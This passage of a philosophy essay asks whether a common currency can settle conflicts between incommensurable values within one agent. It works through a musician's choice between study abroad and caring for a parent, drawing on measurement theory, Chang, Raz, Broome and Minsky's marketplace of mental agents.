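# Can a Common Currency Settle Conflicts Between Incommensurable Values Within One Agent?

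## One agent, several values and no shared scale

In philosophy, an agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake. They conflict when no available option serves all of them best. One old proposal for settling these conflicts is a common currency, a single quantity into which the agent converts an option's scores on different values, so that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Versions of this proposal appear in ethics, economics and neuroscience, along with doubts about whether any such quantity exists.

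Suppose a musician with an ailing parent values both music and caring for the parent. The musician has five options and rates each from 0 to 10 for music and from 0 to 100 for care.

| Option | Music | Care | Raw sum | Sum with music out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a conservatoire abroad | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,010 |
| B: moving in with the parent | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C: part-time study nearby with part-time care | 5 | 50 | 55 | 550 |
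| D: carrying on as now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: the present job with weekend visits | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Adding the raw scores puts B first by a wide margin, but only because the musician happens to mark care out of 100. If the musician marked music out of 1,000 instead, every music score would grow a hundredfold and A would win with 1,010 points to B's 100, although nothing about the conservatoire or the parent would have changed. A overtakes B once the original music scores are multiplied by more than nine. C never leads, whatever the factor. At exactly nine, A and B tie on 100 points and C has 95.

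We can rule out D and E without adding scores across values. An option is dominated when another available option beats it on at least one value and matches or beats it on all the rest. B matches E on music and beats it on care, C beats E on both, and all four of the other options dominate D. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) defend the principle that a dominating option is better, which they call Strong Pareto. They argue that each dimension has a direction, so if one option does better on a single dimension and the two tie on the others, that difference decides between them. No legitimate rescoring changes the order of the options on a single value, so D and E remain dominated under all of them.

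That leaves A, B and C, and a conflict much like one Jean-Paul Sartre made famous. His pupil had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home to help his mother live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents this as a dilemma in which different values favour each option, and which has no systematic resolution if those values have no common measure.

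### What kind of numbers the scores are

Whether a sum of scores is meaningful depends on the scales used. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. An interval scale also gives the relative size of the gaps, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. The standard example is temperature in Centigrade and Fahrenheit. An equation of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, converts one to the other, where a changes the unit and b moves the zero.

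If the musician's ratings for music are merely ordinal, they show only that A beats C and that C beats the other three, which tie. The musician could then just as well write 100, 99 and 0 in place of 10, 5 and 0. C would total 149 points, against 110 for A and 100 for B, so with ordinal ratings any of the three can have the highest total. Interval ratings also show that C lies halfway between the worst and the best option for music, whatever the zero and unit. They still don't show how much a point of music is worth in points of care.

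In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every rescaling that the scales allow. Suppose the highest temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Centigrade, so "today is 1.10 times as hot" fails this test. A ratio of two temperature differences passes, because the zero point cancels out of each difference and the unit cancels out of the ratio. In the musician's case, "A gains as much over C in music as C gains over D" passes, but "B has a higher total than A" fails.

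Changing a scale's zero affects a sum differently from changing its unit. Adding 100 to every music score moves only the zero, and gives B 200 points to A's 120. The order of the totals stays the same, but B no longer has five times A's total. Changing the unit can alter the order too. Suppes and Zinnes show a similar contrast with the claim that everyone in a group has the same sum of weight and height, which is meaningless if the units are free but meaningful if only the zeros are. Both are free on an interval scale, so a sum across two such scales has neither a definite size nor a reliable rank.

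Researchers still disagree about how much to rely on Stevens's types in statistics, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them as a guide for designing statistical software. The reversal between A and B doesn't depend on that dispute, because it follows from the arithmetic however the ratings are classified.

More importantly, Hedden and Nebel point out that bare numbers leave out their units, whereas a quantity such as 5 kg stays the same when written as 5,000 grams. A rule for combining values can likewise name the amounts it trades. "A tenth of the distance from the worst to the best option for music makes up for nine hundredths of the distance from the worst to the best for care" is a definite claim, and renumbering the ratings doesn't change it. It is an exchange rate, because it fixes how much of one value makes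 up for the loss of a given amount of another. Hedden and Nebel conclude that dimensions with different kinds of scale can be combined if we keep track of the units, but they recommend no particular rule. The failure of the raw sum therefore shows only that the two sets of ratings don't contain an exchange rate between music and care. There may still be one, but the musician would have to get it from somewhere else.

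### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this supposed first case of incommensurability was not a true one, because the real numbers put both lengths on a single scale. Her example suggests that two values may have a common measure even if nobody has yet found one.

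Chang recommends distinguishing incommensurable values from incomparable options. Two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable when no positive relation of value (better, worse, equal or any other) holds between them. Incomparability is always relative to some consideration, which she calls the covering value. She also distinguishes a weak claim, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong claim, that no two values share a unit. The two claims are equivalent when music and care are the only values.

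Alternatives can be comparable even when there is no common unit for measuring them. Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, calls this a platitude of measurement theory: one alternative can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. In the musician's case, B is better than E as far as music and care go, even if those two values have no common unit. A and B might be comparable as well. The musician might judge, on reflection, that going home is the better choice without being able to say by how much.

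Incomparability needs a separate argument, and the best-known one starts from Joseph Raz's case of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The same reasoning applies to the musician. Adding a small grant to the conservatoire place makes A a little better than it was, but not clearly better than B. If that is right, neither A nor B is better, and they are not equal. They are then incomparable unless some fourth relation can hold between them. Chang thinks one can, and calls it parity. Others reply that one of the three ordinary relations does hold, but that it is indeterminate which.

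Authors disagree about terminology as well as the facts. According to Chang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The encyclopedia itself calls two options, or more broadly any two bearers of value, "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation at all, so two options on a par are incommensurable but not incomparable. The entry acknowledges that this leaves it without a word for options that can be ranked but not measured, which is an awkward gap in a discussion of common measures. The usage here follows Chang's 2013 article, which applies "incommensurable" to values and "incomparable" to options.

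### What talk of subagents claims

People often describe a conflict like the musician's as a quarrel between parts of the self, one of which wants the conservatoire while the other wants to go home. A sub-goal here is one value that we treat as a separate aim within the agent, and a subagent is a part of the agent that pursues such an aim. *What value subagents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines an agent as a process that makes decisions, where a decision is any behaviour, including thought. It defines a subagent as an agent operating inside another agent, in a system that looks like a single agent from outside. The essay's author used to think of people this way but has largely stopped.

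Taken literally, the claim is that the musician contains at least two decision-makers, and this needs evidence about how minds work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett comes close to it when he argues that behaviour comes from many autonomous subsystems with no central supervisor, much as a termite colony looks purposeful although nobody is in charge. Ismael, in *Saving the Baby*, answers him by examining a system that guides itself with an internal model of itself and its environment. But even if Dennett is right, it wouldn't follow that the musician has one subsystem for music and another for care, since autonomous subsystems might divide the work quite differently.

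As a model, the claim assumes much less. It requires only that each value provide a score or ranking of the options, so that methods devised for groups can apply to one person. Hedden and Nebel treat each dimension of a concept such as goodness as if it were an individual with preferences, without claiming that there are little people in the head. *Why Subagents?* also uses subagents as a formal device, starting from agents with incomplete preferences. The model doesn't remove the conflict. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy, and concedes that many ways of aggregating their preferences fail to produce a consistent order.

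The model can also bring in unjustified assumptions. Voters and negotiators can have grievances and refuse a deal, but values can't. So if someone argues that the musician should choose C because it is fair to both sides, or because both sides would accept it in a bargain, we should ask why fairness or agreement matters when only one person will live with the result.

### Having a currency and justifying one

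The musician has a common currency if something in the way this person chooses converts music and care into one quantity. Whether this happens is a descriptive question. Whether any rate of conversion between them could be justified is a normative question, and the answer to one doesn't settle the other.

The musician will end up choosing something, but that does not prove that the two values were reduced to one, so it does not establish a yes to the descriptive question. Edmonds, whose own example is an agent that wants both income and love, argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that other mechanisms can also produce a choice. Defining the exchange rate by the choice does not help either. Explaining a choice by a rate inferred from that same choice is circular, unless the rate also predicts what the agent does elsewhere.

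If the musician picks A, an observer who assumes a constant rate can infer that a point of music is worth at least nine points of care to this person. That figure is informative only if it also fits the musician's other choices, such as whether to accept a month's tour with an orchestra. If the musician picks C, no constant rate fits, but the observer can keep the common currency by letting the rate vary. If the first five points of music are together worth 60 points of care and the next five only 20, C totals 110, B 100 and A 90. Some currency will fit whichever option the musician picks, so a single choice is no evidence that the musician has one.

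Edmonds goes further with an example from chess. Early in a game, players can't calculate their way to a win, so they use rough indicators such as the number of pieces, how far the pawns have advanced, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. How a player trades these off varies with the position and the opponent, and perhaps even between two matches that have reached the same position. He infers that the trade-off results from the decision rather than driving it. The example is weaker than it looks because chess indicators are means to a single end, and the worth of a means shifts with circumstances, whereas the musician cares about both music and the parent for their own sake. Edmonds also deliberately leaves the empirical evidence aside, though he holds that only such evidence could support the assumption of a single utility. He establishes only that a common currency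 can't be taken for granted.

Evidence about how an agent trades one value against another would not settle how the agent should trade them. Chang imagines a judge who must award first prize in a piano competition to either Anastice or Beatrice, where what matters is musical talent. If the judge defends choosing Anastice by saying that she played the judge's favourite Chopin, Beatrice has every right to be angry. Her complaint is just as good if the judge has always ranked pianists by how much Chopin they played, even though that measure is consistent and predicts every verdict. Similarly, the musician's choices might follow a steady rate of nine points of care to one of music only out of habit or guilt. There might also be good reasons for a particular rate even if no rate fits the choices that the musician, or anyone else, makes.

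## Three things a common currency might do: measure, pay and translate

The phrase "common currency" comes from money, which does several jobs. A shopper can compare a violin with a holiday by looking at their prices, then pay cash for one of them. Writers who say that an agent's values need a common currency may have any of three jobs in mind. A measure shows how much each option is worth. A means of payment is something one part of the agent can give another in return for time, energy or control over what the agent does. A shared language lets each part understand what the others propose.

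The musician would convert music and care into a single quantity, which is a measure. Even if the parts of a mind need some way to pay or understand each other, it doesn't follow that such a quantity exists.

### Minsky's marketplace

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky explained thought as the product of many simple processes and suggested that the parts of a mind might use a currency both to measure and to pay. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as an assembly of parts considered in terms of what it can accomplish as a unit. Minsky's agents are therefore much simpler than subagents, which are closer to agencies with their own goals.

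In *Magnitude and Marketplace*, section 28.2 of the book, Minsky imagines someone choosing between two homes, one with a view of the mountains and the other nearer to work. He finds it strange that anyone could compare scenery with nearness. But a person can judge how much travel time the view is worth, and then only has to compare two amounts of time. Minsky thinks we turn to quantities whenever we can't compare qualities. He thinks communities do the same when they set up currencies, which let people with different goals trade and divide what they share.

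Minsky argues that a common currency can work even for things as unlike as comfort and love because they all compete for limited resources such as space, time and energy, which are largely interchangeable. It takes time to find food, and food keeps us alive for a time, so measuring in food or in time gives much the same result. The value we put on one thing then constrains the values we can put on many others. Once a community has a currency, people start to treat their wealth as a real substance that they can save or waste.

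This explains where a unit might come from, but not how much of one value is worth how much of another. The person choosing a home still has to decide whether the view is worth ten minutes a day or forty. The musician may know that the conservatoire and the parent would each take sixty hours a week without knowing which is the better use of them. Interchangeable resources let us compare how much of a resource each option requires, but the musician's difficulty is in comparing the purposes the hours would serve.

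Minsky then applies the idea to the brain, where agencies could use some quantity to keep track of their dealings with one another. He thinks they need such a quantity even more than people do, because they are less able to appreciate each other's concerns. His glossary defines "exploitation" as one agency's use of another without understanding how it works, and calls this the most common relationship between agencies. A currency would let an agency respond to how much another will give up for something without understanding why the other wants it.

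Minsky suggests that one family of agents might use shared access to a scarce chemical as its currency. Another might use a quantity that is only "computed" and doesn't physically exist, like a bank balance. He suspects that the pleasure of success is the currency of some such scheme. He argues that it is useful to treat pleasure as equivalent to wealth to the extent that success is interchangeable with time, food or energy.

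Minsky offers these as conjectures, and only evidence about brains could confirm them. Whoever pays for something must have less to spend afterwards. If a good rehearsal gives the musician pleasure, the pleasure may register how well it went, but Minsky doesn't explain how the agency responsible would spend it or how another would receive it. Without such a mechanism, pleasure can measure success but can't be used as payment. Agencies could use up a scarce chemical in their dealings, but its amount need not measure what anything is worth.

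Minsky also doesn't expect a market to settle every conflict. Under his Noncompromise Principle, when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and let an independent third one take control.

In the book's next section, *Quantity and Quality*, Minsky warns that comparing magnitudes tends to put an end to thinking, because currencies allow comparisons "only by concealing the differences among what they purport to represent". If you add five and eight and tell a friend only the answer, the friend can't work out which numbers you added. Similarly, someone who heard only that the musician's option C had a raw total of 55 couldn't tell whether it involved any music. Minsky accepts that we often have to choose anyway, and that using a currency is sometimes the only way to do so.

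He adds that most of a currency's properties are conventional. He treats sweetness, for example, as a currency among agencies connected to the sensors that detect sugar, rather than a property of sugar itself, and says those agencies evolved because recognising a source of energy helps a hungry animal. So even if researchers found that a brain used some chemical to settle conflicts, it would be a mistake to conclude that the chemical made the winning option good. Minsky also suspects that quantities matter less in the higher-level operations of the mind. The musician's decision about whether to emigrate or look after a parent presumably involves those operations, so Minsky's marketplace gives only weak support to the idea that the musician has a currency for it.

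### How a price can arise without a common measure

Payment does not require the parties to agree about worth. Suppose the musician has chosen option C, part-time study with part-time care, and must divide 40 daytime hours and 40 evening hours each week. We can model music and care as two subagents that each control 20 daytime and 20 evening hours. Evening hours are more useful for music because ensembles rehearse then, while the parent's meals and appointments are mostly during the day. Neither subagent considers how much the other's aim matters.

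Let *d* and *e* be the daytime and evening hours that a subagent holds. The music subagent ranks holdings by ln *d* + 3 ln *e*, and the care subagent ranks them by 3 ln *d* + ln *e*. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra hour add less than the one before. In a small swap, the music subagent will give up to 3*d*/*e* daytime hours per evening hour, which is three at the start. The care subagent will accept any rate above *d*/(3*e*) daytime hours per evening hour, which is a third at the start. Both gain from a small swap at any rate between these limits.

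Each swap brings the two limits closer together. Suppose the subagents exchange ten daytime hours for ten evening hours. The music subagent then has 10 daytime and 30 evening hours, and the care subagent has 30 and 10. Both limits now equal one, so no further exchange would benefit both subagents. The price of an evening hour is one daytime hour.

*Determinacy Restored*, an account of market equilibrium, describes the same process with two traders, Robinson and Friday, who take the price as given and decide how much to buy or sell. The price is in equilibrium when one wants to sell as much as the other wants to buy. If an evening hour traded for two daytime hours in the musician's week, the care subagent would want to sell 12.5 evening hours and the music subagent would want to buy only 2.5. If it traded for one daytime hour, both amounts would be ten. But with only two traders, neither has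 to take the price as given. Many other swaps would also leave both better off than at the start, and a stubborn subagent could hold out for one of those.

No step here compares music with care. Multiplying the music subagent's whole formula by a thousand would change none of its trades, because it would still rank its own holdings in the same order. The economist Robbins (1932) made this point about ordinary markets. To buy a sixpenny loaf, I have to compare the bread with whatever else sixpence would buy me, but nobody has to compare my satisfaction from the bread with the baker's satisfaction from the sixpence.

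Robbins also argued that science can't make comparisons of that second kind, since introspection doesn't let one person measure what is going on in another's mind. This argument is less persuasive about the musician, because music and care are concerns of the same person, who can reflect on both and might be able to compare them. But Robbins's claim that trade doesn't need the comparison still applies to a single agent.

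### Shadow prices and the problem of units

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, tries to turn this contrast between worth and price into a general law. The preprint defines value as the rate at which an agent converts a scarce resource into progress towards its goal. Agents with different goals have different "frames", and Qian concedes that their values are not cardinally comparable, meaning that amounts of one agent's value can't be compared with amounts of another's. But he claims that price does not depend on the frame.

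The derivation begins with one agent dividing an amount *E* of a resource among several uses. If use *i* receives *e*ᵢ and has the weight *k*ᵢ, the total value is the sum of the terms *k*ᵢ ln *e*ᵢ. Qian gets the logarithm from three assumptions: each extra unit adds less value than the last, the values of independent uses add up, and a change in the unit of the resource changes total value only by a constant. At the best division, moving a little of the resource from one use to another gains nothing, so *k*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ is the same for every use. This ratio, λ, is the agent's shadow price, the value per unit of having slightly more of the resource. Since the amounts add up to *E*, λ = *K*/*E*, where *K* is the sum of the weights. Qian argues that two agents trade the resource until their shadow prices are equal, and that the resulting number belongs to neither agent's frame.

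The algebra is correct for one agent but does not extend to two, because Qian's theorem fixes value only "up to choice of unit". Doubling all of an agent's weights leaves its choices unchanged but doubles its shadow price, λ. Suppose the musician has 40 hours of a single kind to divide, and the weights add up to 10 for music and 100 for care. Equal shadow prices would give care about 36.4 hours and music 3.6. Rescaling the music weights to add up to 1,000 would reverse the shares. Equalising the two shadow prices maximises the sum of the two agents' values, so it fails for the same reason as the raw totals for A and B.

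The agents also have no reason to trade when hours are the only resource. Each gets more value from more hours, so neither would give any away.

Adding a second resource solves both problems. Each subagent then has one shadow price for daytime and another for evenings, and dividing one by the other cancels the unit of value, as in a ratio of two temperature differences. After the ten-for-ten swap, the music subagent's shadow prices are 1/10 for daytime and 3/30 for evenings, so their ratio is one. Multiplying its weights by a thousand would raise both prices to 100 and leave the ratio at one. Trade makes the subagents' ratios equal, and this shared ratio is the price on which agents with different frames can agree. It is the relative price of general equilibrium theory, from which Qian takes this part of his account.

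Qian tested a form of pricing on language models by sending each query to the model that offered the most information per unit of resources used. When tokens (the units of text a model processes) were limited, the method tied with a good hand-tuned rule. When he counted computation instead, it beat a rule that ignored computation but did no better than one that accounted for it. All the models were answering questions with known correct answers, so their results already had a common measure. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a price can connect agents whose goals differ.

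### What the price depends on

An equilibrium price depends on what each party starts with. In the musician's week, we can keep the rankings the same and change only the share of the hours that each subagent initially controls.

| Music's starting share of both kinds of hour | Price of an evening hour, in daytime hours | Music ends with | Care ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.6 | 4 daytime, 20 evening | 36 daytime, 20 evening |
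| One half | 1 | 10 daytime, 30 evening | 30 daytime, 10 evening |
| Three quarters | about 1.67 | 20 daytime, 36 evening | 20 daytime, 4 evening |

The price nearly triples from the top row to the bottom because a richer music subagent bids up the evenings it likes, even though neither music nor care has become more or less valuable. All three outcomes are efficient, meaning neither subagent could do better without the other doing worse. Efficiency therefore rules out wasteful timetables, as dominance ruled out D and E, but it doesn't single out one of the three rows. The LessWrong essay *selection processes for subagents* makes the general point that a competitive market may reach very different efficient end points depending on the initial distribution of wealth.

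A market also doesn't need an overall measure of its own. *Why Not Subagents?* revisits an earlier argument that a market of traders who each maximise a utility function can be impossible to exploit even though the market itself doesn't maximise one. On that argument, the market's preferences are incomplete because what it will accept depends on the path it has taken. If so, working prices inside an agent would not prove that the agent as a whole had put a value on everything.

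The price does carry some information about worth. At a price of one, an extra evening hour does as much for music as an extra daytime hour does, and the same is true for care. But each comparison is between two kinds of hour with respect to a single value, so neither shows how much music is worth in terms of care. The price also doesn't depend on the quality of the traders' reasons. The economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, held that the market price depends only on what people are prepared to pay or accept, and not on why a buyer wants bread rather than milk. If the musician wanted evenings just as much, but out of vanity rather than love of playing, their price would be the same.

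So someone needs a standard for setting the budgets. One proposal comes from work on moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is torn between a theory that tells her to fund deworming pills for distant children and one that tells her to support local soup kitchens. They find it attractive for her to divide her money in proportion to her credence, or degree of confidence, in each theory. Because the shares depend only on her credences, Jane can set them without comparing the value of deworming on one theory with the value of soup on the other.

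The musician has no such standard, because there is no doubt that both music and care matter. Kaczmarek and colleagues also acknowledge that proportional shares don't work in every case. Some options can't be divided. A person can't half-push someone in front of a trolley, and the musician can't spend half of each day at a conservatoire abroad and half at the parent's bedside. The musician can trade hours within option C, but that doesn't by itself settle the choice between A and B. Shares spent separately can also cancel out. In one of their examples, Jane gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, and she has achieved nothing according to either of the two theories she is torn between.

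Equal budgets aren't neutral, because they depend on how we count the subagents. If we divide care into one subagent for the parent's health and another for the parent's company, equal shares give care two thirds of the hours instead of half. Budgets might instead follow habit, with more going to whichever value usually won in the past, but the price would then only reflect earlier choices, including bad ones.

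The musician could instead decide the shares by asking how important music and care are. That may be sensible, but it brings back the comparison that trading was supposed to avoid, and the price comes only after that comparison. Some standards, such as a promise, don't need such a comparison. If the musician has promised the parent three days a week, care has a claim to those days whatever they are worth. The resulting price is then only as well justified as the promise, and it still gives no exchange rate between music and care.

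### Describing the options without measuring them

A common currency might also serve as a shared language that translates between agents. Minsky's *Internal Communication* argues that translation gets harder as the two languages get smaller, because an agent that does very few things is unlikely to do anything that corresponds to what another agent does. If two agents have nothing in common, no translation is conceivable. His *Communication Among Agents* describes the small agents involved in putting an apple into a pail. One of them, Get, is too specialised to understand a request for an apple. It simply switches on, at the right time, the agents that find and grasp things, and those agents can get the information they need without any message from Get. Agents can therefore coordinate with very little communication.

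Subagents for music and care would have more in common than that, since both concern the same person's life. Suppose each could understand a full description of every option, including the timetable, the travelling, the quality of the teaching and how often the parent would be alone. They might then learn that the parent's house has room for a piano, so option B need not leave the musician with no music at all. That would make the conflict less severe without anyone having measured anything.

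But suppose the descriptions are complete and the scores haven't changed. Whether A or B has the higher total still depends on how we scale the music scores. Both subagents could accept every fact about the conservatoire and the parent's needs and still lack a shared measure of the options, because those facts don't determine which scale to use.

A good enough language might also let each subagent explain how much an option matters to it, but these explanations need not show which subagent's option matters more. The music subagent could report that nothing matters more to it than the conservatoire, and the care subagent could report the same about moving in with the parent. Both reports could be true, because each compares an option only with others that the same subagent might get. The musician, who understands both reports, may be able to judge which option matters more, but that comparison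 is not part of the translation.

A measure can also exist without a shared language. If each subagent received only a total for each option, both could tell which option scored highest without understanding what the other cared about. Payment needs a little more shared language, since the parties to a swap must at least agree on what counts as an evening hour, though neither needs to know what the other will do with it.

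## Does a reasoned choice between values need a common measure?

Neither trading hours nor describing the options more fully tells the musician whether the conservatoire (A) or the parent's house (B) is the better choice. Some people think that only a common measure could. If they are right, a musician without one can still pick an option but can't have an adequate reason for picking it. Their argument runs as follows:

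1. A reasoned choice between two options rests on a comparison of them.
2. Comparing options that serve different values requires a common unit for those values.
3. So without a common unit, no choice between such options is a reasoned one.

According to the philosopher Henry Richardson, people widely assume something like the view that a reasoned choice between values needs a common measure. Richardson (1994), in *Value incommensurability*, explains why this assumption leaves so little room for thought. If all values share a measure, deliberation means maximizing whatever the measure counts, and nobody questions the measure itself. If they don't, rational deliberation about conflicting values seems impossible. But the conclusion that there is little room for thought follows only if both premises are true, and philosophers have attacked each of them.

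### Ranking options without a unit

The second premise conflates ranking with measuring, which section 1 distinguished. The best evidence that we can rank across values comes from cases where one option is clearly better. Chang compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Mozart is clearly more creative, although composing and painting call on different kinds of creativity. If that difference prevented us from comparing Mozart with Michelangelo, it would also prevent us from comparing him with Talentlessi. Similarly, saving a stranger from severe trauma is better overall than sparing yourself a small inconvenience, even though the first act is morally good and the second only prudentially good.

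Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), is more worried than Chang about choices without a common measure, but he accepts comparisons of this kind. He describes two situations in which the lack of a common unit is not a problem. In the first, one value is definitely more important than the other, so a society with basic liberties and enough wealth ranks above one with more wealth and no liberties. In the second, the values are equally important but one of the differences is trivial, so a society with much more liberty and very slightly less equality is better, other things being equal. The musician's choice between A and B fits neither situation, because neither music nor care is definitely more important and both differences are large.

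Easier judgements may still help by limiting the exchange rate. Suppose the musician is sure that a concert tour worth one point of music would not justify leaving the parent alone after an operation, which would mean 14 fewer points of care. The musician is just as sure that a weekly lesson worth one point of music does justify having a neighbour do the parent's shopping, which would mean six fewer. If there is a constant rate, it lies between six and 14 points of care per point of music.

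That range is enough to rank some options. A weaker conservatoire scoring 6 for music and 10 for care would total at most 94, so B, with 100, would beat it at every rate in the range. But A and B tie at a rate of nine, so the range doesn't rank them. The musician can therefore compare some options across the two values without knowing the exact rate between them, and the second premise is false as a general claim.

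Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, denies that values can be comparable without being commensurable. He adds that counterexamples alone could not refute his conceptual argument, because the intuitions behind them might be mistaken. That is possible, but his theory would need to be very well supported to justify doubting that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi.

### Four claims about conflict

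Philosophers who deny that values have a common measure may mean quite different things. Williams (1981), in *Conflicts of values*, credits Isaiah Berlin with insisting that there are many values, that they can conflict, and that they don't reduce to one another. These conflicts need not set one group of people against another. Queloz (2023), in *The Dworkin–Williams debate*, quotes Williams's remark that a person with a generous range of values could find the conflict "enacted in himself". A pluralist of this sort might hold any of the following claims, which go roughly from weak to strong:

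1. No single value settles every conflict.
2. In some conflicts, no third value, independent of the two that conflict, settles the matter.
3. In some conflicts, no value settles the matter, whether it is a third value or one of the two.
4. Reason never settles a conflict between values.

Only the first of these claims is needed to deny that there is a universal currency, and it does not imply the others. A promise might settle one of the musician's conflicts and loyalty to a friend another, so that every conflict had an independent value to settle it but no single value settled them all. The second claim doesn't imply the third either. If the parent needs an ambulance during a rehearsal, care itself settles what to do, without any outside value. And if the third claim were true of the choice between A and B but the ambulance case remained easy, the fourth would be false. So if someone argues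 that the musician's choice must be arbitrary because there is no universal currency, they move from the weakest claim to the strongest without arguing for the steps between.

Richardson distinguishes strong from weak commensurability. According to the original 2007 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong commensurability is the thesis that one common value gives a true ranking in every conflict. Weak commensurability requires only that some value gives a true ranking in each conflict, possibly a different one each time. The first claim on the list denies strong commensurability, and the third denies both. The entry lists Donald Regan as a defender of the strong thesis, and Richardson, Williams and David Wiggins among those who reject both.

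Wiggins also offers a more modest definition, on which two values are incommensurable if there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all the situations where they figure. A person can still judge soundly in each situation. The musician might rightly give up a rehearsal for the parent one week and refuse to the next, even though no formula covers both choices. Wiggins calls such choices the "common or garden variety" and uses a separate label for tragic choices, in which no true ranking exists.

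### A small improvement to the conservatoire

Even if many comparisons need no unit, A and B might still be incomparable. The small improvement argument, which section 1 introduced through Raz's lawyer and clarinettist, is meant to show that incomparable pairs exist. According to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a similar argument about preferences goes back at least to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published a version he attributed to Howard Raiffa.

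Let A+ be the conservatoire place with a small travel grant for extra visits home, which raises its care score from 10 to 12. If neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B can't be equally good either.

The premise that A+ is better than A is safe, because A+ dominates A. Regan disputes the premise that neither A nor B is better than the other. He points out that these judgements concern very different things and are hard to get right, so we are entitled to say only that we don't know which is better. B might be better than A by 20 points without the musician realising it, which would explain why the grant makes no difference.

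Chang replies with an example in which an appointments committee must compare Eunice, a metaphysician, with Janice, a moral philosopher. The members read everything the two have written, consult experts, deliberate at length and conclude that neither is more talented than the other. Chang takes this to be a judgment about the candidates, not an admission that the committee can't tell who is more talented. If so many careful people are wrong about such cases, she argues, Regan must explain why.

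Her reply works better for the committee than for the musician. A committee has seen how earlier appointments turned out and can consult other experts. The musician faces this choice once, with a great deal at stake and little idea of what life abroad or at home would be like. The musician's failure to find a difference between the options is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than the committee's would be.

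Large improvements can also fail to decide the matter. Within the musician's range of rates, A+ beats B only at rates above 8.8, while A beats B only at rates above nine. To beat B at every rate in the range, the conservatoire would need more than 40 points for care, four times its present score. Grant (2014), in a thesis on judicial reasoning, argues that even a large improvement may not make one of two incommensurable options uniquely correct. This counts against the suggestion that A and B are nearly equal in value, since a gain of 20 or 30 points ought then to decide between them.

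### Vagueness or a fourth relation

John Broome responds to such cases by saying that words like "better" are vague. He asks us to hold one option fixed and line up versions of the other from worst to best. If we hold B fixed in the musician's case, the weaker conservatoire, which loses to B at every rate in the range, is at one end of the line. A conservatoire that scores 10 for music and 45 for care is at the other end, and it always beats B because it totals at least 105. A and A+ fall in a zone between these two, and Broome asks what is true in that zone.

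Broome calls the indeterminacy hard if it is false that A is better than B and false that B is better than A, and soft if both claims are neither true nor false. He argues that it is soft, as when a man who has lost some of his hair is a borderline case of baldness. We can treat each rate between six and 14 as an acceptable way of making "better" precise. A is better than B at some of these rates and worse at others. The first premise of the small improvement argument, that neither is better, is then not true, so the argument doesn't establish that A and B are incomparable.

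Broome's technical argument that vagueness of this kind rules out hard cases depends on what he calls a collapsing principle for comparatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several published counterexamples to that principle. A simpler argument for his view is that everyone already has to accept that some words are vague, so we should not add a mysterious kind of incomparability if vagueness can explain the same cases.

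Chang accepts all three premises but denies that they show incomparability, because she thinks options can also be on a par. She starts with the idea of a difference that favours neither side. For example, London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart by air, but that distance has no direction. She suggests that two options can similarly differ in value without either being better.

To show that options like these are comparable, Chang lines up artists between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. She argues that a small improvement in the same respects can't make Mozart incomparable with the next artist, so he is comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. By the same reasoning, B is comparable with A, because B is comparable with the weaker conservatoire and we can reach A from there by improving the music a little at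 a time.

The musician's range of rates shows where this reasoning might go wrong. With its care score held at 10, a conservatoire that scores 6.4 for music totals at most 99.6, so B beats it at every rate. One that scores 6.5 totals up to 101, so B no longer beats it at every rate. A tenth of a point therefore determines whether the musician can rank the pair. A defender of vagueness would expect this, since some borderline cases of a vague word differ only slightly from clear ones. Chang's principle about small differences is appealing, but it needs its own defence.

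The dispute between vagueness and parity affects whether the musician may choose option C, part-time study with part-time care. As section 1 showed, C does not come first at any constant rate. If each rate is a way of making "better" precise, then C is not the best option however we make the word precise. The musician should then rule it out, even though nobody can say whether A or B beats it. But if the three options are on a par and nothing more can be said about how they compare, no option is better than C, and the musician may choose it.

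### Must a reason rest on a comparison?

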